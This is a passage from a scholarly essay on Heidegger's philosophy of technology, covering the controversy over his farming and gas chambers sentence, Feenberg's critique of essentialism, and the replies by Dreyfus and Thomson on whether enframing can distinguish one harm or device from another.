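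The comparison with farming is also weak as an explanation. Farmers in the United States and Denmark mechanised too, and neither country built extermination camps. Enframing may help explain how officials could process human beings by timetable. But on Heidegger's account it prevailed in all industrial countries alike, so it cannot explain why officials did this in one country and not another, or why they did it to Jews. Historians have to turn to antisemitism, dictatorship and war to explain that.

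Lacoue-Labarthe objects that Heidegger leaves out the victims, while Gordon objects that he leaves out the murderers. Gordon observes that Heidegger never uses the word "murder", and that "fabrication of corpses", which names no producer, suggests a machine running by itself. He also objects that mechanised farming keeps alive millions of people who would otherwise have starved. In his view, Heidegger equates technologies of sustenance with technologies of murder. That overlooks the distinction between the same and the equal, but it is fair to say that Heidegger left out the difference between sustaining people and murdering them.

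Heidegger's omission of the murderers is more than a matter of style. In his *Country Path Conversations*, a set of dialogues from the end of the war, one speaker discusses the "human individuals and gangs" behind the visible effects of what he calls the devastation. The speaker says that these people must start and sustain the effects, but never the devastation itself, so they can only ever be "of a subordinate rank". The speaker despises them as mediocre functionaries. If Heidegger agreed with his speaker, which is likely though not certain, then he thought the people who ran the camps were guilty of carrying something out but had not caused what mattered most.

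Gordon thinks that Heidegger did assign blame in other writings, and did so monstrously. In his private notebooks of the 1930s, Heidegger accused the Jews of helping to spread the "empty rationality" of the technological age, and he came to believe that Nazism had succumbed to the same spirit. Gordon infers that Heidegger saw the Jews as embodying the logic that destroyed them. This inference combines remarks from different places, and the Bremen lectures contain no such claim. But it shows how such a general explanation can end up blaming the victims.

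Emmanuel Levinas, who had studied under Heidegger and whose father and brothers the Nazis murdered, was more troubled by what Heidegger did not say. In *As If Consenting to Horror* (1988) he asked whether Heidegger's peacetime silence about the gas chambers did not amount to a kind of consent. He wanted a response to the dead, which a better theory of technology would not have given him.

In *Industrial agriculture and concentration camps or the will and evil*, Vadén (2014) considers the farming sentence a good summary of Heidegger's view of technology, but also finds the genocide lost in it "as a drop in the sea" of the West's forgetting of Being. Both judgements seem correct. The sentence follows from how Heidegger thinks about technology, so his admirers can't easily dismiss it as a lapse of taste, though critics can't show from it alone that he thought farming was as bad as genocide.

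### Classifying, ranking and preventing the four

Heidegger's concepts group the four items together without distinguishing among them. They do separate mechanised farming from older farming, since the peasant protected his crops while the food industry demands a yield. The closest he comes to a distinction among the four is the idea, in "Die Gefahr", that the camps turned people wholly into stock and deprived them of their deaths. A sympathetic reader could develop this into a real difference between a camp and a farm, but Heidegger did not. He also extended the idea to famine, which made it less useful for distinguishing one mass death from another.

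Heidegger does not rank the four. They could be ranked in his own terms, by how completely each turns human beings into stock, and the camps would then come far above the farms. But a hydrogen bomb can kill a million people without anyone having counted, stored or processed them, so it might rank below a badly run hospital that treats its patients as a supply. Anyone who finds that absurd is judging by deaths, or by the intention to kill, rather than by Heidegger's measure. Heidegger was not inclined to count deaths, and in 1955 he said that something uncanny threatens humanity even if the hydrogen bombs never go off.

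The lecture offers no remedies. Heidegger's defenders can reply that he was not trying to offer any, only to describe what the four examples have in common. That reply is fair as long as the common feature isn't supposed to be what matters most, but Heidegger thought it was. The people who acted on these harms did not need it. Allied armies ended the camps, and courts tried some of the men who had run them. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, American and British aircraft flew in food, much of it from mechanised farms.

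## What does Feenberg accuse essentialism of?

In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg writes that Heidegger argues so abstractly that he "literally cannot discriminate between electricity and atom bombs, agricultural techniques and the Holocaust". The second pair recalls the 1949 sentence about farming and the gas chambers. On its own the remark looks like a moral accusation, but in the essay it is one step in an argument about reform, which runs roughly as follows:

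1. Heidegger locates the essence of technology in how modern people engage with the world, and not in what devices are for.
2. This engagement is either an attitude or something that designers build into the devices.
3. If it is only an attitude, people could free themselves without changing a single machine. Feenberg thinks the experience of environmentalists refutes this.
4. Heidegger's defenders say it is more than an attitude, because it gives the modern world its material and institutional form. In that case his critique should yield criteria for changing machines and institutions.
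5. But Heidegger treats every modern technology as an expression of the same enframing, so he gives no reason to prefer one to another.
6. He also rejects a return to older techniques, and describes no modern alternative.
7. So the only thing left for people to change is their attitude, which the defenders had said was not the point.

Electricity and atom bombs illustrate the fifth step. Feenberg makes four objections in this essay and in his book *Questioning Technology* (1999), though he doesn't number them. Some are about classification (whether we can use Heidegger's account to describe how two harms differ), and others are about remedies.

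| Objection | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| The account is too abstract to separate cases | Classification |
| It is ambiguous between an attitude and the design of devices | Remedy |
| It turns one historical form of technology into a destiny | Remedy |
| Its essence is either empty or full of unacknowledged social content | Both |

### What Feenberg keeps from Heidegger

Feenberg rejects the common-sense view that technology is a neutral tool. He agrees with Heidegger that modern technology is far more destructive than any earlier kind, and that people who adopt a device for one purpose make many other choices without noticing. Thomson quotes his description of technology as "an environment within which a way of life is elaborated".

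In *Heidegger, Marcuse and the Critique of Technology*, Feenberg takes an example from Lauriston Sharp. In an Aboriginal community in Australia, only adult men could own stone axes, which they lent to women and children for their usual tasks. Missionaries then gave steel axes to anyone who helped with the mission's work. The men lost their position as lenders, trade and social relations broke down, and even the community's beliefs about the cosmos collapsed.

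Someone who asked only how well an axe cuts would miss most of this harm. But the case also suggests why Feenberg wants a less general account than Heidegger's. The harm depended on who had owned the old axes and who handed out the new ones, and a farmer who bought the same steel axe in Sydney suffered no such harm.

Feenberg also accepts that technology must have some general features, or nobody could distinguish it from anything else. He criticises constructivists, who study how social groups shape the design of particular technologies, for producing so many separate case studies that the larger questions about modern society disappear. He accuses essentialists of trying to get "a whole theory of history" out of a few abstract properties.

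### Too abstract to separate cases

Feenberg's first objection is that enframing applies to a power grid and a bomb in just the same way, so Heidegger's account "literally cannot" distinguish them. But an account can fail to mention a difference without being unable to recognise it. A chemist who says only that diamond and graphite are both carbon can still explain, by the arrangement of the atoms, why one is hard and the other soft. So Heidegger's silence proves little by itself. The objection depends on whether anything in his account could explain the difference between the grid and the bomb, as the arrangement of atoms explains the difference between diamond and graphite.

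Heidegger saw a difference, as his 1954 remark about the two uses of atomic energy shows. In *Heidegger's Essentialist Responses to the Challenge of Technology*, Tabachnick thinks Heidegger is telling readers to shift their attention from good and bad technologies to the essence of technology. On this reading, Heidegger set the difference aside. He treated countries in a similar way, claiming that Russia and America are the same "from a metaphysical point of view". Tabachnick finds it hard to understand how he failed to recognise the obvious differences between American democracy and Soviet totalitarianism. But his qualification suggests that he didn't deny those differences and only thought they were not metaphysical.

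Feenberg says that in Heidegger's account electricity, atom bombs and the rest are "merely different expressions" of enframing. He therefore accepts that Heidegger leaves some differences between them, but "merely" implies that Heidegger gives those differences no importance.

Enframing alone gives Heidegger no way to distinguish a power grid from a bomb by the harm they do. The concept has some internal structure, because he lists the operations that make up the power system, from unlocking energy to distributing it. One could use this list to separate the two, since a grid keeps the operations going for years and a bomb releases its energy all at once. But a firework also releases its energy all at once, and nothing in the list refers to anyone getting hurt. To say what is wrong with a bomb, one needs concepts such as killing, which Heidegger was free to add but which don't come from enframing.

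So "literally cannot" is about right for Heidegger's concept but too strong for Heidegger himself. Whether this is a fault in the concept depends on what it is for. Feenberg says in the later piece that Heidegger's critique "does not address any particular technology", and that its object is technological revealing. If so, failing to distinguish a grid from a bomb may not be a fault, much as it isn't a fault in a theory of grammar that it fails to distinguish truths from lies.

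However, Heidegger did use his theory to judge particular technologies. He compared the power station unfavourably with the old wooden bridge, and the food industry with the peasant's field. In his reply to Thomson, *The Ontic and the Ontological in Heidegger's Philosophy of Technology*, Feenberg argues that Heidegger judged particular technologies badly because his ontology was flawed. This seems a fairer version of the objection, since anyone who uses enframing to explain what a dam does to a river can also be asked what a bomb does to a city.

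### An attitude or a design?

Feenberg can't tell from Heidegger whether the turbines at the Rhine power plant would have to change if everyone who worked there came to see the river as more than a supply of water power. If enframing is an attitude, curing it could leave every machine unchanged, and the people living downstream of a polluting factory would be no better off. If enframing is part of how engineers design devices, the cure has to include redesign, and Heidegger should be able to say what needs redesigning.

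Heidegger's defenders reply that a way of revealing is not a state of anyone's mind, and compare it with the religious form of the medieval world. Feenberg extends the comparison by calling power plants "the gothic cathedrals of our time". Medieval builders expressed their faith in stone, so one would expect to find enframing in the layout of a power plant, and perhaps to be able to remove it by changing the design.

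Feenberg suggests one criterion that readers might derive from Heidegger. If the trouble with modern technology is that it stores up nature's energy, a technology that didn't would be better. This would be a bad rule for engineers, since it would favour some large hydroelectric plants over a mill pond. Feenberg doesn't test the rule this way, but its failure supports his suspicion that Heidegger has no usable criteria.

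In a note, Feenberg says he would revise his view if someone showed him how a change in "technological thinking" would affect the design of actual devices. He has heard "principally waffling" from Heidegger's defenders. One of them told him that art and technique would merge again in a Heideggerian future, but couldn't cite a text. Feenberg therefore doubts that Heidegger's work is as relevant to ecology as its admirers suppose.

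In *Questioning Technology*, Feenberg argues more generally that essentialism "confounds attitude with object". He agrees that modern societies are obsessed with efficiency and that this obsession influences many designs, but he denies that it is the essence of technology. His example is a house. To its builder, a house is a combination of wiring, plumbing and heating. The people who live there know that its warmth depends on electricity, but to them the warmth also means security and welcome. Someone who described the house only as a set of efficient devices would be mistaking the builder's view of it for the house itself.

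Feenberg also draws on Marx to explain why Heidegger is ambiguous. A price expresses a relation between the people who make goods and the people who buy them, yet people trade goods as though price were a physical property like weight. Feenberg thinks technology seems purely functional in much the same way. This appearance is an illusion, but it has real effects because people constantly act on it. He concludes that Heidegger's problem lies "somehow in between" attitude and design.

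That explanation weakens his own objection, because if there is something in between, the second step of his argument offered a false choice. Prices, for example, are neither private opinions nor parts of the goods, and people change them by changing how they trade. Heidegger's defenders could say that enframing also consists in practices, and that new practices would eventually lead to different machines, but they would still have to tell Feenberg which practices and which machines.

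### From one kind of technology to a destiny

Feenberg defines essentialism as interpreting something that belongs to a particular period through a concept that stands outside history. He accuses Heidegger of this, though Thomson objects that Heidegger meant his notion of essence to be historical. Feenberg argues that Heidegger recognises only two kinds of making, ancient craft and modern technology, with a sharp break between them. After the break, the basic form of modern technology stays the same whatever else happens, and people can only wait and hope for technological thinking to end.

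Feenberg denies that there was such a break. People throughout history, including the builders of the pyramids, have used things as raw materials, measured and planned precisely, managed other people's work and built on a large scale. He thinks only the exorbitant role of these practices is new, and he blames capitalism for it. The modern enterprise pursues production and profit without the responsibilities to people and places that used to go with technical power, so it can extend technical control to workers and to land that custom once protected.

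Feenberg's main example is the deskilling of work. Learning a craft used to mean choosing a way of life, until capitalist managers began to operate workers like machines. If Feenberg is right, a deskilled worker suffers from decisions that people could have made differently, and a Heideggerian who attributes the loss to enframing treats those decisions as destiny. This matters in practice because workers and legislators can oppose a management decision but have no way to change the history of Being.

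Feenberg himself raises the obvious objection that neither Russian nor Chinese communism, nor Islamic fundamentalism, nor "so-called 'Asian values'" has produced a fundamentally different stock of devices. He answers that the communist regimes were never an alternative, since they imported capitalist technology and management methods. That may be true, but an essentialist will ask why governments that had got rid of their capitalists still chose to import this technology and these methods.

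Feenberg's argument is stronger for smaller changes. *Questioning Technology* mentions women who demanded changes to childbirth procedures and AIDS patients who demanded access to experimental treatment. These cases suggest that public pressure can change medicine, but not that it can change whatever Heidegger was describing. Feenberg asks how anyone can know in advance that such efforts will not affect the fundamental problems. Nobody can, so an essentialist who rules out any effect is claiming too much.

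Tabachnick objects that Feenberg wrongly equates essentialism with determinism. He points out that Heidegger supported the Nazis partly because he thought they could transform the modern relationship with technology, which someone resigned to fate would be unlikely to do. But that was two decades before Heidegger published the essay that Feenberg criticises, and in his last interview he said that only a god can save us. The example shows that he once believed in political action against technology, but not that his later account leaves room for it.

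### Empty or smuggled content

Feenberg also asks whether definitions like Heidegger's have enough substance to support a theory of the modern world. If "enframing" means only that people treat things as stock on call for use, it covers a blood bank, where staff keep donated blood sorted by type and ready for patients. Blood banks save lives, and nothing in the definition gives a reason to object to them. A concept with so little content fits practices with very different values, so it can't be grounds for condemning any of them.

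Feenberg accuses essentialists of smuggling social content into their definition of technology and then attributing the result to technology as such. Suppose, for example, that enframing also includes a drive for the highest yield at the lowest cost, with no regard for the people in the way. We can then condemn a reservoir that floods a village without condemning the blood bank, but only because we have added a description of how some organisations behave under some laws. In Feenberg's view, this content comes from Western capitalism, and a definition of technology that relies on it is ethnocentric.

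The thin version wrongly groups the blood bank with the reservoir. The fuller version classifies them better, but it also changes the remedy, because the villagers now have a complaint against the authority that ignored them and can make it without any theory of technology.

Heidegger has a way out of the dilemma. The danger he describes is that things will come to appear *only* as resources. That condition isn't empty, since a blood bank doesn't meet it as long as the staff also see their donors as people. It also doesn't describe capitalism. A critic could therefore fear the ontological danger without hidden assumptions. But the danger concerns a whole age and gives no reason to flood one valley rather than another.

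### No criteria for reform

Feenberg brings the same charge against the German social theorist Jürgen Habermas, though Habermas's major works hardly mention technology. Habermas distinguished work, in which people try to control the world, from interaction, in which they try to understand one another. He later argued that markets and administrations use money and power to coordinate people without discussion, and that modern societies go wrong when these methods spread into areas such as family life and education. Unlike Heidegger, he considers technical action more or less neutral as long as it stays within its proper sphere. Feenberg groups him with Heidegger because both explain modern society through a very abstract concept of technical action, and neither expects technology to take a fundamentally different form in another culture. Habermas therefore wants only to adjust the boundaries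 of the technical sphere. In a note, Feenberg asks whether he is being unfair and answers that Habermas's defenders talk of a philosophy of technology that goes further, but that to his knowledge none of them has developed it.

Feenberg's deeper complaint applies to both. He argues in *Questioning Technology* that if the essence of technology stays the same whatever happens to particular technologies, then reforming them is irrelevant to the philosophical issues, however desirable in practice. An essentialist can at most recommend tighter boundaries around technology. A hospital might follow this advice by using fewer machines in childbirth, but would not learn from it which machines to keep or how to improve them. Feenberg finds it paradoxical that such severe critics of technology, like technocrats, imply that public struggles over technology achieve nothing fundamental.

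The lack of criteria counts against Heidegger's further idea that enframing matters most, because people who accepted that idea would have little reason to care which reforms succeed. The lack of criteria doesn't show that he was wrong about enframing itself.

Boundaries also work better for some technologies than for others. Governments can put atom bombs outside the boundary by agreeing to have none. But as Feenberg says, no modern society can do without electricity, so people have to decide where to build the dams, what fuel to burn and who gets connected first.

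## How do Dreyfus and Thomson answer?

Dreyfus and Thomson both defend Heidegger, but only Thomson was replying to Feenberg. Dreyfus's *Heidegger on gaining a free relation to technology* (Dreyfus, 1997; Spanish translation, Dreyfus, 2024) first appeared in 1995, in a volume Feenberg edited with Alastair Hannay. It can't be a reply to Feenberg's *Questioning Technology*, which came out four years later. The opponent Dreyfus names is Habermas, who saw Heidegger as one more reactionary rebel against technology. Simon Fraser University's *Symposia on Questioning Technology*, a list of conference sessions on Feenberg's book from 1999 and 2000, doesn't include Dreyfus among the respondents.

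Thomson contributed two papers to an exchange with Feenberg that the journal *Inquiry* published in 2000. He read the first in San Jose in July 1999 and thanked Dreyfus for comments in the published version. He read the second in Albuquerque in 2000, and Feenberg responded to both.

### Distress and destruction

Dreyfus thinks Heidegger's mature view concerns the human distress that comes from the technological understanding of being, "rather than the destruction caused by specific technologies". But he admits that anyone who wants to see Heidegger as an enemy of machines can find support in his texts. In 1955, for example, Heidegger complained that nature was turning into a gigantic petrol station, and that radio and television were now closer to country people than the fields around their farms.

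Dreyfus uses "understanding of being" to mean the sense of what things and people are that is built into a society's shared practices. For example, people throw away a polystyrene cup after using it, but a Japanese family hands down a delicate teacup for generations, even though it keeps tea less hot and has to be washed. The polystyrene cup still serves someone's wish for a drink, but modern technology goes further. Under enframing, people pursue efficiency and flexibility for their own sake. Dreyfus illustrates this with HAL, the computer in the film *2001*. When HAL is asked whether it is happy, it answers that it is using its capacities to the full and that a rational entity could want nothing more.

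On this view the danger would be greatest if technology succeeded. Dreyfus contrasts current problems, such as ecological destruction, nuclear danger and consumerism, with "the devastation that would result if technology solved all our problems". He cites a passage in which Heidegger says that human beings are threatened by the belief that they could make life bearable and happy for everyone by the peaceful release and storage of natural energy. A perfectly ordered society devoted to everyone's welfare would therefore complete the technological understanding of being. "Distress" is an odd word for this, because the people in such a society wouldn't feel any. Dreyfus must mean a loss that people can suffer without noticing, like that of a man whose friends only pretend to like him.

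Dreyfus's distinction is real, and it explains why Heidegger wrote so little about the differences between a dam and a bomb. But it leaves every particular harm on the same side. Governments decide whether to fight a nuclear war, which could kill millions of people in a day. Ecological destruction is mostly a side effect of what billions of people do for other reasons, and it can take decades. Consumerism may kill nobody, and the people it harms join in willingly. Dreyfus ends his list with "et cetera", which could also include the crushed hand and the flooded village. So he largely accepts Feenberg's description of Heidegger but denies that it describes a fault.

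Dreyfus thinks particular harms matter. The new understanding of being that Heidegger hopes for would come suddenly, like the moment when a drawing of a duck turns into a rabbit. He contrasts this with the slow work of cleaning up the environment, which he says is also necessary. He adds that once people stop treating efficiency as the only goal, they can discuss the pros and cons of each technology as it comes up.

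This is sensible, but someone still has to find out what the pros and cons are. A committee choosing between two dams would need to know how many families each would displace and how likely each was to burst. Dreyfus's Heidegger would warn the committee not to assume that the dam with cheaper electricity is the better choice. That warning is useful, but it applies to both dams.

Dreyfus also answers Feenberg's question whether the turbines on the Rhine would have to change. He argues that people can have the most advanced devices without the technological understanding of being, as in Japan, where the television set and the household gods share a shelf. On this view, the turbines could stay as they are. Dreyfus avoids Feenberg's objection about pollution by treating the clean-up as a separate job, but this leaves Heidegger's critique of technology with no role in the clean-up.

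### Is the ontological danger worse than nuclear war?

Heidegger compares the dangers of nuclear war and technology in the *Memorial Address*, a speech he gave in his home town of Messkirch in 1955 (English version in *Discourse on Thinking*, Heidegger, 1966). He distinguishes calculative thinking, which plans and reckons with a view to results, from meditative thinking, which asks what the results mean. A third world war might annihilate humanity, he says, but a far greater danger threatens precisely when the danger of such a war has passed. He grants that this sounds strange, but argues that the technological revolution might so captivate people that they come to accept calculation as the only way of thinking. They would then have thrown away their own nature, which he takes to be meditative. If the hydrogen bombs never explode, he expects an uncanny change in the world, and he finds it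 even more uncanny that nobody is prepared for it.

One might defend this by saying that some losses are worse than death. People have chosen to die rather than betray a friend or give up their faith, and someone who could no longer do anything but calculate might have lost something comparable. But those people chose for themselves, while a nuclear war would kill a great many people who would rather have lived. Those people could still mourn a parent or sit and think, whatever Heidegger thought of the age they lived in.

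By Heidegger's own standard, annihilation is also at least as bad as the danger he considers worse. If what matters most is that human beings keep thinking meditatively, a war that kills everyone ends that too.

A harm that nobody can undo is probably worse than one people can escape, and Dreyfus and Thomson both insist that people can escape from enframing. Peck (2015), in *Das Gestell and Human Autonomy*, an undergraduate thesis that defends Heidegger against Feenberg, argues that enframing could never completely destroy human autonomy. He cites *We* and *The Machine Stops*, two stories in which characters briefly break free of a society organised on technical lines. If he is right, even a thoroughly technological society might recover. That possibility helps Heidegger's defenders answer the charge of fatalism, but it makes it harder for them to defend his ranking of enframing as the worse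 harm.

Their argument would be stronger if the war left survivors. Suppose the war killed a hundred million people and the rest rebuilt, while the triumph of calculative thinking would impoverish everyone's life for thousands of years. Someone who cared mainly about the long future of humanity could reasonably call the second worse. But they would reach that conclusion by comparing numbers of people and lengths of time, which is calculative thinking. This case also differs from Heidegger's, since he was speaking of the complete annihilation of humanity.

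A Heideggerian might say instead that the technological understanding of being is the deeper danger because it led to the bomb. Even if it did, a cause needn't be worse than its effect. Carelessness may start a fatal fire, but the deaths are still worse than the carelessness.

A more modest claim in the speech is easier to accept. Many people in 1955 were already worried about the hydrogen bomb, and a public warning signed by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had appeared that July. Hardly anyone was worried about what Heidegger feared, and a philosopher can reasonably spend his time on a danger that others neglect. This would be a good reason to give the speech, but it doesn't show that the neglected danger is the greater one.

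Heidegger's former student Günther Anders shows that a severe critic of technology needn't rank the dangers this way. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Martin Heidegger and Gunther Anders on Technology* (2019), he made people uncomfortable by talking incessantly about Hiroshima and then insisting on discussing Nagasaki too. He dwelt on the fact that the Allies defined crimes against humanity on 8 August 1945, two days after the first bomb and a day before the second. Anders seems to have thought the problem of evil was the bomb itself.

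### Three kinds of essentialism

In his first paper, Thomson denied that Heidegger was an essentialist about technology and called Feenberg's reading "hermeneutically violent" on this point. In the second, *What's Wrong with Being a Technological Essentialist?* (Thomson, 2000), he accepts the label but argues that Feenberg objects only to three varieties of essentialism, not to essentialism as such.

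| Variety | What Feenberg objects to | Thomson's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ahistoricism | Heidegger abstracts the essence of technology from its social and historical setting | His concept of essence is historical |
| Substantivism | He has technology follow a logic of its own, so people can only submit | He is a substantivist but not a fatalist |
| One-dimensionalism | He treats all technologies as the same at bottom | He does, but this doesn't make him reject them all |

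Lopes (2015) thinks Thomson is right about Feenberg's target. Feenberg calls for an anti-essentialist philosophy of technology at the start of *Questioning Technology*, and a few pages later he offers a theory of the essence of technology as a social phenomenon. Thomson points out that by the last chapter Feenberg is recommending a historical concept of essence. Thomson thinks Feenberg modeled this concept on Heidegger's.

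Thomson bases his answer to the charge of ahistoricism on the verbal sense of *Wesen*. Enframing is how things show up for people now, so it had a beginning and may have an end. In his 2005 book *Heidegger on Ontotheology*, Thomson connects enframing with Nietzsche. Heidegger thought that metaphysics gives each period its basic sense of things by answering both what all beings are and what highest being or ground they depend on. He called this combination ontotheology. As Daniel Dahlstrom explains in his review *Heidegger on Ontotheology*, on Thomson's reading Heidegger thinks the present period follows Nietzsche, for whom everything consists of forces that combine and break apart with no goal beyond their own increase. People who understood the world this way would find it natural to treat everything as a resource.

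Dahlstrom agrees that "ahistorical" is, in one obvious sense, the wrong word for Heidegger. But he doubts that this is a complete defense, because Heidegger may still not be concrete enough for Feenberg's purposes.

The doubt is justified, because Heidegger and Feenberg are interested in different kinds of history. Heidegger's consists of a few changes in how people understand being, over more than two thousand years, while Feenberg's includes who owned the stone axes and which managers deskilled their workers. Heidegger's kind can distinguish a Greek temple from a power station, but not a power station from an atom bomb or a mechanised farm from an extermination camp, because each of these pairs belongs to a single period. So Thomson can be completely right about ahistoricism without answering the complaint about electricity and atom bombs.

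That complaint falls under one-dimensionalism, where Thomson concedes the most. He accepts that Heidegger gives all modern technology one essence, but considers this harmless because it doesn't require rejecting technological devices wholesale. Dahlstrom adds that Thomson finds some liberating potential in contemporary technology, though he emphasizes changing how people understand things more than changing the devices.

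This shows that Heidegger was not a Luddite, but it does not answer Feenberg's complaint that Heidegger gives people no reason to prefer one technology to another. Someone who would keep every device, like someone who would destroy them all, does not distinguish between them. To answer Feenberg, Thomson has to find something in Heidegger that favours one device over another. He makes a start in a note to his first paper, where he proposes the ability to let a device go as a criterion.

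Thomson still groups very different technologies together. In *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (Thomson, 2025), he discusses nuclear weapons, genome engineering and generative AI in terms of one historical way of disclosing the world. He thinks people can see what these alarming developments give them to think about only by "at least briefly stepping back from the intensifying demand to act". How long they should step back surely depends on the harm. The operators of a leaking chemical plant have only minutes to think, while people can take years to think about what chatbots are doing to education.

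### Destiny and fate

Thomson agrees with Feenberg that Heidegger was a substantivist. For Heidegger, the most essential thing about technology is how it alters the way reality shows up, and people can't control that. He said in the Memorial Address that no commission of statesmen, scientists and technicians, and no conference of business leaders, could brake or direct the history of the atomic age.

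Thomson denies that this is fatalism. He quotes Dreyfus, who says that the understanding of things as resources has been building up since Plato and dominates people's practices, but that "we are not stuck with it". In their terms, enframing is a destiny and not a fate. A mother tongue is a destiny in roughly this sense. A child doesn't choose it, and nobody designed it, yet it affects what she finds easy to say. It would be her fate only if she could never learn another language.

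Heidegger's speech supports Dreyfus and Thomson. He says people would be at the mercy of technology's superior power if they gave up any intention of setting meditative thinking against calculative thinking.

It is less clear what anyone should do. Dreyfus says a new understanding of being can't be the goal of a crash programme like the one that put men on the moon. In the meantime, people can protect practices that are marginal because they aren't efficient, such as friendship, backpacking in the wilderness and drinking the local wine with friends. He hopes these will one day come together around something that shows a whole culture what matters, as the temple did for the Greeks. He thinks this nearly happened at the Woodstock music festival, but admits that the totalitarian version of such a community can be disastrous.

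The example of Woodstock at least gives the hope some concrete meaning. But nobody could use this advice to decide what to do about a polluted river, and Dreyfus doesn't claim that they could.

Thomson defends Heidegger against the charge of passivity by arguing that releasement has an active side, which Feenberg recognises in places. But Thomson thinks Feenberg is probably right that Heidegger's proposals leave no room for making technology more democratic. He blames this on Heidegger's "excessively dim view of democracy", not on essentialism. This distinction makes little difference to anyone who hoped to find a remedy in Heidegger.

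Dreyfus and Thomson both repeat an idea of Heidegger's that is harder to defend. Dreyfus reports that, for Heidegger, people are still thinking technologically when they treat their situation as a problem to solve, and even when they tally it as loss and catastrophe. Thomson suggests in a note that wilful attempts to manage technology risk reinforcing the outlook behind it. If this applied to particular harms, an engineer who inspected a dam for cracks would be adding to the danger. So would anyone who compared two accidents by counting the dead, or who carried out the environmental clean-up that Dreyfus calls necessary. The idea is much more plausible if it covers only attempts to take charge of how a whole age understands things. Heidegger's defenders need that restriction, because otherwise they would have to regard the attempt to tell harms apart as part of the problem.

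### Feenberg's replies

In *Constructivism and technology critique* (Feenberg, 2000), Feenberg answers the first paper. He says that nostalgia clouds Heidegger's work, despite his followers' efforts to find a progressive theory of technology in it. He values Heidegger's fragmentary start on describing how people deal with technology from day to day, and uses it to develop a distinction from the French thinker Michel de Certeau. Managers control a technical system strategically, from above, while the people under them use it tactically, adapting it to their own purposes. Feenberg says that Heidegger never applied his own approach in this way.

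*Questioning Technology* argues that Heidegger unknowingly adopted the manager's point of view because he didn't look at modern technology from within. Thomson grants that Heidegger had little experience of such technology. He owned no television and wrote more than a hundred book-length manuscripts by hand. But Thomson finds it remarkable that, as early as 1942, Heidegger saw the shift from handwriting to the typewriter as a symptom of the move toward enframing.

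How easily harms can be told apart depends partly on the point of view. To the manager of a power company, the river, the workforce and the land upstream are all things to allocate, much as Heidegger says they appear under enframing. But a press operator and a family in the valley would never mistake their own injuries for each other's. If Heidegger described technology mainly from the manager's point of view, that would help explain why its victims are so hard to distinguish in his work.

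In *The Ontic and the Ontological in Heidegger's Philosophy of Technology*, Feenberg calls Thomson persuasive on several points but not on the main one. Both think Heidegger's judgements of particular technologies were flawed. Thomson separates those judgements from Heidegger's ontology, but Feenberg thinks the ontology led to them.

If Thomson is right, Heidegger's unfair remarks about radio and farming don't undermine the idea of enframing, but that idea can't support sound judgements about them either. If Feenberg is right, the ontology affects how people judge particular technologies, and it led Heidegger to judge them badly. Thomson seems to want a position between these. Dahlstrom reports that, on Thomson's account, the change Heidegger hopes for both requires and brings about changes at the ontic level. That is a good reply to the charge of passivity, but it again raises Feenberg's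 question of which changes these would be.

Li and Hu (2025) write that the long debate between those who study particular technologies and those who defend Heidegger's ontology "has yielded scant results".

Feenberg clarified his view of essence in a 2006 symposium in the journal *Techné*, where Dahlstrom and Robert Scharff criticized his book *Heidegger and Marcuse*. Dahlstrom accused him of overlooking Heidegger's new concept of essence. In *Reply to Dahlstrom and Scharff*, Feenberg (2006) answers that he had covered the main point, that Heidegger means an active "essencing" and not a fixed "whatness". He also agrees that essences in this sense belong to the revealing that gives people a world, and that scientists can't discover them as they discover facts about particular things. So by 2006 at the latest, Feenberg accepted the reading of *Wesen* that Thomson had accused him of missing.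 He still thinks that enframing is one socially conditioned way of implementing technology and not the inevitable destiny of modernity. Heidegger's defenders therefore can't answer his complaint about atom bombs just by explaining what *Wesen* means.

Feenberg also returned to the sentence about farming and the gas chambers. He now says it would be "cruel and unusual commentary" to suppose that Heidegger meant a moral equivalence. But he asks how anyone could use Heidegger's critique to distinguish the two, if the objection to technology is that people stockpile energy and materials and put them to work. This is a better objection than the one about electricity and atom bombs, because it targets the critique rather than Heidegger himself. Dreyfus would answer that people can discuss such differences case by case, and Thomson would answer that the critique doesn't require anyone to give up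 farming. Neither of them finds the difference between a farm and a camp in enframing itself.

Feenberg prefers Marcuse's idea of the affirmation of life, which favours social and technological arrangements that help people exercise and fulfil their capacities. Dahlstrom calls the idea empty. Feenberg replies that it can't be reduced to a set of principles, and he admits that it is hard to justify philosophically. The idea has some content, since it lets us immediately distinguish the farm from the camp. It is less useful for judging a reservoir that floods some people's homes and provides light for others.

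## Can a Heideggerian judge one device differently from another?

Feenberg complains that Heidegger gives people no reason to prefer one device to another. Several of Heidegger's followers have tried to find one. Thomson asks whether people can let a device go. The philosopher Albert Borgmann compares what devices leave for people to do. Dreyfus and Charles Spinosa think Borgmann is too strict, and ask whether the people who use a device can still live in other ways.

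All of these are more practical than enframing. To test whether they can distinguish harms, we can apply each to two devices that do very different damage and see where any difference in the verdicts comes from.

### Letting a device go

In the *Memorial Address*, Heidegger advises people to use technical devices but stay free enough of them to let go at any time. He calls this attitude releasement (*Gelassenheit*), and someone who has it has a free relation to technology. In his first reply to Feenberg, Thomson turns this advice into a minimum test. People with the right attitude to television or the internet must at least be able to live without it.

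Thomson's example is the Amish, the Christian communities in North America known for refusing much modern technology. He relies on a 1999 article in *Wired*, which describes Amish who leave their mobile phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls won't interrupt their time together. They may live with a new device for years before deciding whether to accept it, and they have accepted high-tech barbecues but not cars. Thomson thinks they may have achieved Heidegger's free relation to technology.

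The Amish judge one device differently from another, but they do so by asking, in words Thomson quotes, "what will build solidarity and what will pull them apart". This differs from asking what they could let go. An Amish farmer who borrowed a car for a month could probably give it back easily. The problem with cars is that families who own them can work and shop miles from their neighbours, which the Amish learned by watching what happened to other people. The Amish also use the word *Gelassenheit*, but they mean yielding one's own will to God and the community. Heidegger said that his releasement was not a surrender of self-will to the divine will, so the shared word makes the example look more Heideggerian than it is.

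A device's effect on solidarity is also a poor guide to its effect on physical safety. Some of the strictest Amish have refused to put an orange safety triangle on the back of their buggies, partly because they find the colour too worldly. The triangle doesn't divide a community if everyone has one, and it helps keep drivers from hitting families at night.

Thomson admits that his test needs refining, because a pacemaker fails it. A patient whose heart can't keep its own rhythm can't let the pacemaker go, whereas a man who never takes his handgun out of its drawer can easily let the gun go. The test also separates Feenberg's pair, electricity and atom bombs, but it favours the bombs. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990 without disrupting daily life, which it could not have done with its power stations.

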